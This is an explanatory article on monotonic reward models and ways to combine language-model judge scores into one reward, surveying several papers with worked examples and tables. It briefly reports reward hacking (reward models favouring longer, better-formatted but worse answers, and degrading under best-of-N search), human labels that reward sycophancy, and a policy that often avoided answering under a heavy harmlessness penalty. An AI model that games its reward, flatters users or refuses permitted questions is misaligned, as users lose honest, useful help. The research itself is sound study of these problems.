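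Combining the constraint with a human comparison settles some more pairs. If a person prefers C = (0.8, 0.2) to B = (0.5, 0.5), any outcome at least as good as C on both attributes must score higher than any outcome no better than B on both. For example, (0.85, 0.3) must beat (0.4, 0.45), although neither dominates the other. But if outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this comparison settles only about 2% of the random pairs that dominance leaves open.

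The number of dominated pairs is a poor predictor of how much a monotonic network will gain. In the auctions of Weissteiner and colleagues, the monotonic network usually ranked bundles better, although dominance determined the order of almost none of the test pairs.

### How the need for data grows

Theory also shows what happens if monotonicity is the only assumption. Isotonic regression fits numerical data with whichever monotone function has the lowest squared error. Han, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Isotonic regression in general dimensions*, prove that for n data points on a regular grid, its worst-case squared error shrinks in proportion to

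n^(−min{2/(d+2), 1/d}),

apart from logarithmic factors. No other method can achieve a faster rate for every bounded monotone function. The exponent determines how much more data it takes to halve the error:

| Attributes | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 2.8 times as much |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4 times |
| 5 | 1/5 | 32 times |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1,024 times |

For a linear model, by comparison, twice as much data halves the error due to noise, however many attributes there are. Simple monotone functions are easier to learn than the worst case. If the true function is constant on each of k boxes, the error shrinks in proportion to (k/n)^min(1, 2/d), where n is the number of data points and d is the number of attributes. With ten attributes, halving the error still takes 32 times as much data.

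These results concern numerical targets and long-run rates, so we can't use them to predict the accuracy of a reward model trained on 20 comparisons. They show that with five or ten attributes, monotonicity is too weak to be the only assumption. A builder also needs to restrict the shape of the score, for example by limiting its slopes, allowing few interactions or starting close to a weighted sum.

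### Choosing well with few samples

Finding one good outcome can take far less data than learning the whole function. In *Hedging on the Frontier*, Wegel, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) study how to choose an AI model for a new task given every candidate's error on K benchmarks but only n examples of the new task. They assume weak monotonicity, meaning that a model at least as good as another on every benchmark is also at least as good on the new task. The error on the new task is then a monotone function of the benchmark errors, just as a monotone reward is a function of attributes.

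Under this assumption, at least one of the best models lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model dominates. Wegel and colleagues' method has two steps:

1. Choose a small set of N frontier models such that, for any candidate, some model in the set is at most t worse on every benchmark.
2. Test those N models on the n examples and pick the one with the lowest average loss.

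If losses lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen model's expected loss exceeds the best candidate's by at most

ω(t) + √(2 log(2N/δ) / n).

Here ω(t) is the largest possible increase in loss on the new task when no benchmark gets worse by more than t. If the new task's loss is a weighted average of the benchmark losses, ω(t) is at most t.

The number of benchmarks, K, affects the bound only through log N, where N is the number of models needed and never has to exceed (1 + 1/t)^(K−1). With t = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000 examples, three benchmarks need at most 121 models, and the bound is 0.23. Ten benchmarks may need over two billion models, but the bound rises only to 0.32. With suitable t, the bound grows roughly as √(K/n), and Wegel and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Many frontiers need far fewer models than the maximum,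 especially when a few balanced models lose very little on any benchmark.

The result does not apply directly to comparisons. Here the builder can use each example to measure the loss of every candidate, but from a comparison the builder learns only which of two outcomes a person prefers. The bound is also too loose to be useful for very small samples. With three benchmarks and 20 examples it is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible loss of 1.

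Real benchmarks satisfy the assumption only approximately. In HELM and VHELM, which collect test results for language models and vision-language models, Wegel and colleagues found combinations in which a dominated model did better on the new task. They therefore propose a version for a finite set of candidates that starts with the frontier and admits more dominated models as examples accumulate. A reward-model builder could likewise enforce a doubtful constraint while comparisons are scarce and relax it later.

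Wegel and colleagues also point out that monotonicity becomes a weaker assumption as the number of benchmarks grows, because fewer models dominate one another. It likewise becomes weaker as a reward model is given more attributes. Adding an attribute, such as measured quality alongside price, can remove an exception to a constraint, but it also leaves more pairs whose order must be learned from comparisons.

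## Combining judge scores and predicted feedback into one reward

A reward model for text can work with only a few attributes if a large language model reads each answer and scores it on several named qualities. A small function called an aggregator then combines the scores into one reward, and human comparisons are needed only to determine how much each score counts. The scoring instructions define what a high score means, so for most qualities we know whether a higher score is better, and the aggregator can be monotone in those scores.

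### An example with three judges

Suppose three language-model judges mark answers out of ten for accuracy, clarity and sources, and a person makes two comparisons:

| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| (8, 5, 4) | (5, 7, 6) | (3, −2, −2) |
| (7, 8, 3) | (6, 4, 6) | (1, 4, −3) |

Adding up the marks gets the first comparison wrong, by 17 to 18, so the builder needs to fit weights. But two comparisons cannot determine three weights. If the preferred answer leads by exactly 1 both times, the weights must have the form

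w = (13, 2, −14) / 63 + t · (2, 1, 2),

where t can be any number. Changing t has no effect on either lead, so it depends entirely on the training method:

| Method | t | Weights | Score of (7, 6, 8) | Score of (7, 6, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights, unconstrained | 0 | (0.21, 0.03, −0.22) | −0.14 | 0.97 |
| Smallest weights, none negative | 1/9 | (0.43, 0.14, 0) | 3.86 | 3.86 |
| Weights closest to 0.4 each | 2/9 | (0.65, 0.25, 0.22) | 7.86 | 6.75 |

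The unconstrained aggregator gives a 75% chance that the person prefers the answer with worse sources. The constraint rules this out but leaves a tie. The third method breaks the tie by pulling the weights towards an equal average instead of towards zero, which is a sensible default when the builder included every judge for a reason. The constraint is still necessary because, without it, pulling each weight towards 0.1 would leave the weight on sources at −0.11.

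A weighted sum may be enough to combine three marks. If clarity matters more when an answer is accurate, the builder can instead use one of the monotonic networks from the earlier sections.

### Aggregators that learn without constraints

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, combined scores from ten judges, each with a written rubric for a quality such as truthfulness, harmlessness or conciseness. They used 2,000 answers from UltraFeedback, 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. A language model, not a person, labeled each answer by playing one of 14 personas, such as a child, a professor or a chief executive, and giving an overall score.

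One aggregator was an MLP with a single hidden layer of 32 to 128 ReLU units. The other was a generalised additive model (GAM), which draws a separate smooth curve for each judge's mark and adds up the results. Neither had sign constraints. Their R², the share of the variation in scores that they explained, compares with simpler methods as follows:

| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
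| Average of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Linear regression | 0.544 |
| GAM | 0.575 |
| MLP | 0.578 |

Part of this gain would not help a reward model. Sprejer and colleagues describe the linear baseline as a regression on the judges' average. If so, it only stretches and shifts the average, which raises R² but cannot change the order of any two answers. The remaining gain, from 0.544 to 0.578, is small. The GAM's R² rose more, to 0.695, when its target was the average score of all 14 personas instead of one random persona's score.

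*LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner et al., 2024) used real human labels. Its training set had 250 artificial conversations about Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Twenty-four professional annotators provided 741 sets of ratings, each with answers to nine questions on topics such as naturalness, citations and overall satisfaction. GPT-3.5 answered the same questions, and a small network learned to predict each annotator's answers from GPT-3.5's. Some of the network's weights were shared by all annotators, and others were specific to one annotator. The network trained on all nine questions first and then only on overall satisfaction.

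For the test, 13 of the annotators held 223 real conversations with the assistants and rated them on a scale from 1 to 4:

| Prediction of overall satisfaction | Typical error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own overall mark | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| The same mark, adjusted for each annotator | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| All nine questions, no personal weights | 0.601 | 0.198 |
| All nine questions, with personal weights | 0.422 | 0.350 |
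| Also given the annotator's other eight answers | 0.289 | 0.717 |

The extra questions and the personal weights both helped. In the last row, the same kind of network did far better with the annotators' own answers, which suggests that the quality of the marks limits the result more than the aggregator does.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two measures conflict. On the artificial conversations, the network's typical error was 0.396, compared with 0.82 for always guessing the average, which would mean that it explained about three quarters of the variation. But the reported correlation was 0.401, which can account for at most 16% of the variation. For a reward model, the correlation is the safer guide because it is closer to a measure of ranking.

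### What a constraint would change

The GAM would be easy to make monotone. Its reward is a sum of curves, so it is monotone in a judge's score if that judge's curve never falls. The MLP would need non-negative weights and an activation other than ReLU, since ReLU with non-negative weights would make the reward convex.

The builder would still have to consider each of the ten judges separately. Truthfulness and logical consistency are good candidates for a constraint. Explanatory depth is not a good one, because the personas include both children and professors, and a child may want a simpler explanation.

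Harmlessness is also a good candidate for a monotonicity constraint, but the constraint might achieve little. Sprejer and colleagues found that the harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least to the GAM's predictions. Even with the constraint, its score could have no effect on the GAM's output unless the builder also requires a minimum slope.

A constraint would also give some protection against changes in the judges. Sprejer and colleagues distorted the scores in ways that kept each judge's ordering of answers, for example by making the judges harsher. The R² of the plain average fell by up to 40%, while the learned aggregators were fairly stable. If every judge scored one answer at least as high as another before such a distortion, they would still do so afterward, so a monotone aggregator would never rank that answer lower, even without retraining.

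LLM-Rubric would need different inputs before anyone could constrain it. For each question, its network receives the probabilities that GPT-3.5 assigns to the marks 1, 2, 3 and 4. These add up to about 1, so one cannot rise while the others stay fixed. The builder could use the probabilities of at least 2, at least 3 and at least 4 instead:

| Probabilities of 1, 2, 3, 4 | At least 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|
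| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 |

Moving probability from a lower mark to a higher one raises at least one of the new inputs and lowers none. A network that is monotonic in these inputs would therefore never predict lower satisfaction in response to higher marks from GPT-3.5. The monotonicity constraint would have to apply to the sum of the common and personal weights, and the network would have to output a single score instead of four separate probabilities.

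Whether this would improve predictions depends on how accurate the judge's scores are. GPT-3.5's ratings of redundancy had a correlation of only 0.03 with the annotators' ratings. People may well dislike redundancy, but their satisfaction won't necessarily rise with a score that measures it so poorly. A negative weight can correct for a judge that is systematically wrong, but the constraint would prevent that.

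### When the labels reward the wrong thing

The builder may sometimes want to overrule the human labels. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024) used comparisons by GPT-3.5 to train separate preference models for a dozen principles, including factuality, toxicity and sycophancy, and then fitted a weighted sum of their scores to a dataset of human preferences. Only sycophancy received a negative weight, so the answers people preferred were more sycophantic than those they rejected.

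A monotone aggregator would keep this weight at zero or above. Williams notes that this constraint slightly lowers accuracy on the dataset but may produce a reward closer to what developers want. The constraint reflects a decision about how the policy should behave, and the constrained model would do worse on held-out comparisons from the same people.

### Aggregators with a fixed formula

Williams also compared seven formulas for combining the scores. Besides a weighted sum, they included the lowest score, a low quantile, the median and the geometric mean. The table applies six of them to an uneven answer and a balanced one, using equal weights for the sum:

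| Formula | (9, 9, 3) | (6, 6, 6) | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| Lowest score | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Median | 9 | 6 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | 6.24 | 6 | Yes, if no score is negative |
| Soft minimum | 3.03 | 6 | No |
| Average minus half the variance | 3 | 6 | No |

Williams requires the formulas to be monotone in each score, but the last two are not. The soft minimum is an average that gives low scores more weight. With scores of 0 and 1 and a temperature of 1, it equals 0.269. If the second score rises to 2, the result falls to 0.238, because the score doubles but its weight falls by more than half. The variance penalty can also lower the reward when the best score improves, because the scores then disagree more. A monotone alternative to the soft minimum is −log(e^(−a) + e^(−b)), which rises from −0.31 to −0.13 in the same example.

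Despite these differences, all the formulas worked about equally well. Williams measured accuracy for every formula except the variance penalty, and all six predicted preferences better than a single preference model trained on general principles. Williams then used each formula to train GPT-2-medium, and GPT-4 compared the resulting policies. The differences between formulas were indistinguishable from noise. Because the test used a small, old model, the formula may still matter under stronger optimisation. The results suggest that separating the principles helped more than the choice of formula for recombining them.

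Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed a formula from economics, where the Inada conditions describe a good that is extremely valuable when scarce and adds almost nothing when plentiful. Their Inada reward transformation has three settings: a threshold τ, a penalty factor β for scores below it, and a parameter γ that controls how quickly returns diminish above it. With the settings they found best (τ = 0, β = 2, γ = 1), the transformation of a harmlessness score h is

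f(h) = log(1 + h) if h is above 0, and 2h otherwise.

The reward is f(h) plus the helpfulness score, so it is monotone in both scores. Its slope in h is 2 below the threshold, 1 just above it and 0.25 at h = 3. Suppose one answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness. A plain sum ranks the first answer higher, by 2 to 1.5, but the transformed reward ranks the second higher, by 1.41 to 0.

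This result depends on where zero lies, which comparisons don't determine. Adding 3 to every harmlessness score would fit the comparisons equally well, but the transformed rewards would become 4.69 and 2.50, putting the harmful answer first again. The builder therefore has to set the zero point separately, for example by having people mark some answers as just acceptable. Unlike STAIR's reward, this one still rises with helpfulness when an answer is harmful.

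Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained one Gemma 2B model with the transformed reward and another with a plain sum, then had a larger Gemma model compare their answers. Leaving out ties, the model trained with the transformed reward won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. Counting each tie as half a win, its harmlessness figure was 61%, which implies more than half of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

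Most of the benefit seems to come from the extra penalty. Removing the diminishing returns made harmlessness slightly worse and helpfulness slightly better. Removing the extra penalty severely reduced helpfulness, because the model often avoided answering. Both the plain sum and the transformed reward are monotone, so the experiment compares aggregator shapes and cannot show whether monotonicity itself helps.

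### Non-negative weights on learned features

The aggregators so far take marks with names. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, apply a sign constraint inside an ordinary language-model reward model instead. Their Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) computes

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ₁₀₂₄Φ₁₀₂₄.

The language model computes the θs, which are features of a single answer, and the Φs are weights that apply to all answers. Both are zero or positive. The model represents them as probability distributions, and training combines the Bradley–Terry loss with a penalty that keeps these distributions close to a prior. The design is meant to be sparse, with most features near zero for any one answer and most weights near zero overall. If a feature reflects an accidental pattern such as formatting, a weight near zero mostly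 removes its effect on the reward.

The score never falls when one of the θs rises. As with other learned features, this guarantees nothing about how the score responds to accuracy, length or any other named attribute. Duan and colleagues point out that the language model computing the θs can represent non-monotonic interactions.

A builder cannot tell which direction of a feature is good from a description written afterwards. GPT-5 described one feature as a sign of low-quality or chaotic outputs and another as compliance with unsafe requests, but neither feature can lower the score if its weight is non-negative.

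BNRM improved the reward model in several tests. With 40,000 training pairs and Gemma 2B, accuracy rose from 68.8% to 74.2% on data like the training set, and from 64.5% to 72.5% on RewardBench. In a test with smaller datasets, BNRM trained on 1,000 pairs did as well on RewardBench as an ordinary reward model trained on 20,000. This is encouraging for anyone with few labels, although one person would usually provide far fewer than 1,000 pairs.

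The evidence on reward hacking is more mixed:

- **Length.** On test pairs in which the worse answer is longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123. But ordinary reward models ranked only about a third of these pairs correctly, and the two versions of BNRM gained just 2.7 and 2.0 percentage points. They still usually preferred the worse answer.
- **Best-of-N sampling.** As the search became stronger, the answers chosen by an ordinary reward model got worse according to a separate reference model, while BNRM's choices stayed in line with it.
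- **Reinforcement learning.** GPT-4.1 preferred a Llama model trained with BNRM to the original Llama in 50% of comparisons and the original in 22%. Two human experts who compared 50 pairs preferred the trained model 51% of the time and the original 31%. The opponent was the model before this training, so these results show that training with BNRM helped, but not that it helped more than training with an ordinary reward model.

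BNRM differs from an ordinary reward model in the signs of its weights, its sparsity, and its treatment of uncertainty, so these comparisons cannot separate the effects of the three.

### Predicted behaviour at Kuaishou

Recommender systems face a similar problem on a much larger scale. For each video, a model predicts the chances that a user will click, like, follow, comment or forward, and the system must combine these predictions into one ranking score, often with a formula that engineers tune by hand. *UMRE* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the formula at the video company Kuaishou with a learned one.

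UMRE first passes each prediction through its own integral-based monotonic network, as described earlier. This network also receives features of the user and the video, so the curve can vary across users and videos. A second network then uses the user's history and the predictions to compute a weight for each transformed prediction, and the final score is the weighted sum.

Xu, Liu and colleagues state that the final score inherits the monotonicity of the first step, but their equations don't guarantee this. The equations allow negative weights, and they allow the weights to change with the predictions. Suppose the transformed predictions for likes and follows are a and b, with weights 1 and 2 − a. When b = 3, raising a from 0 to 1 lowers the score from 6 to 4. Positive weights that are fixed or depend only on the user would restore the guarantee for a given video.

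The curves also differ between videos, so a video with a 4% predicted chance of a like can receive a higher transformed value than one with 5%. Without user and video features in the curves, the ranking measure for clicks in the table below fell from 0.771 to 0.631.

The measure, NDCG@3, is higher when the videos a user responded to appear near the top of the first three places, and its maximum is 1. The offline tests used two public datasets, KuaiRand and Tenrec, and several other methods of combining the predictions:

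| Dataset and behaviour | UMRE | Best other combined score |
|---|---|---|
| KuaiRand, clicks | 0.771 | 0.606 |
| KuaiRand, likes | 0.315 | 0.145 |
| Tenrec, clicks | 0.601 | 0.580 |
| Tenrec, likes | 0.330 | 0.310 |

Adding the monotonic transformation usually improved the other methods too. For an MLP on KuaiRand, the measure for likes rose from 0.129 to 0.217. For logistic regression, the measures for clicks and likes improved, but the measure for forwards fell from 0.036 to 0.029. These tests compare each method with and without the transformation. An unconstrained network with the same inputs would have been a better control, because the transformation also adds parameters and features.

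In the online test, UMRE and the existing formula each served 5% of the traffic on a platform with over 400 million users. UMRE increased likes by 5.5%, follows by 2.7%, forwards by 5.0% and comments by 6.4%, with reported margins of error all below 0.8 percentage points. A system with monotonic components can therefore work at this scale, though this one learned from millions of recorded interactions. The test compared the whole system with a hand-designed formula, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the monotonic components.

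### A test with existing data

None of these six papers compares a monotone aggregator with an unconstrained one on scarce human labels. The LLM-Rubric data released by Hashemi and colleagues could support such a test without new annotation, because thirteen annotators rated both artificial and real conversations. For each annotator with enough ratings, an experimenter could turn 20 ratings of artificial conversations into comparisons and train the same aggregator on them with and without the monotonicity constraint. The experimenter could then test both versions on that annotator's real conversations, which number about 17 on average.

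Seventeen conversations form 136 pairs, though many would be ties on a four-point scale. GPT-3.5's marks were poor on several questions, so a current language model could mark the same conversations again. Running the test with both sets of marks would show whether the constraint helps or hurts when the judges are unreliable.
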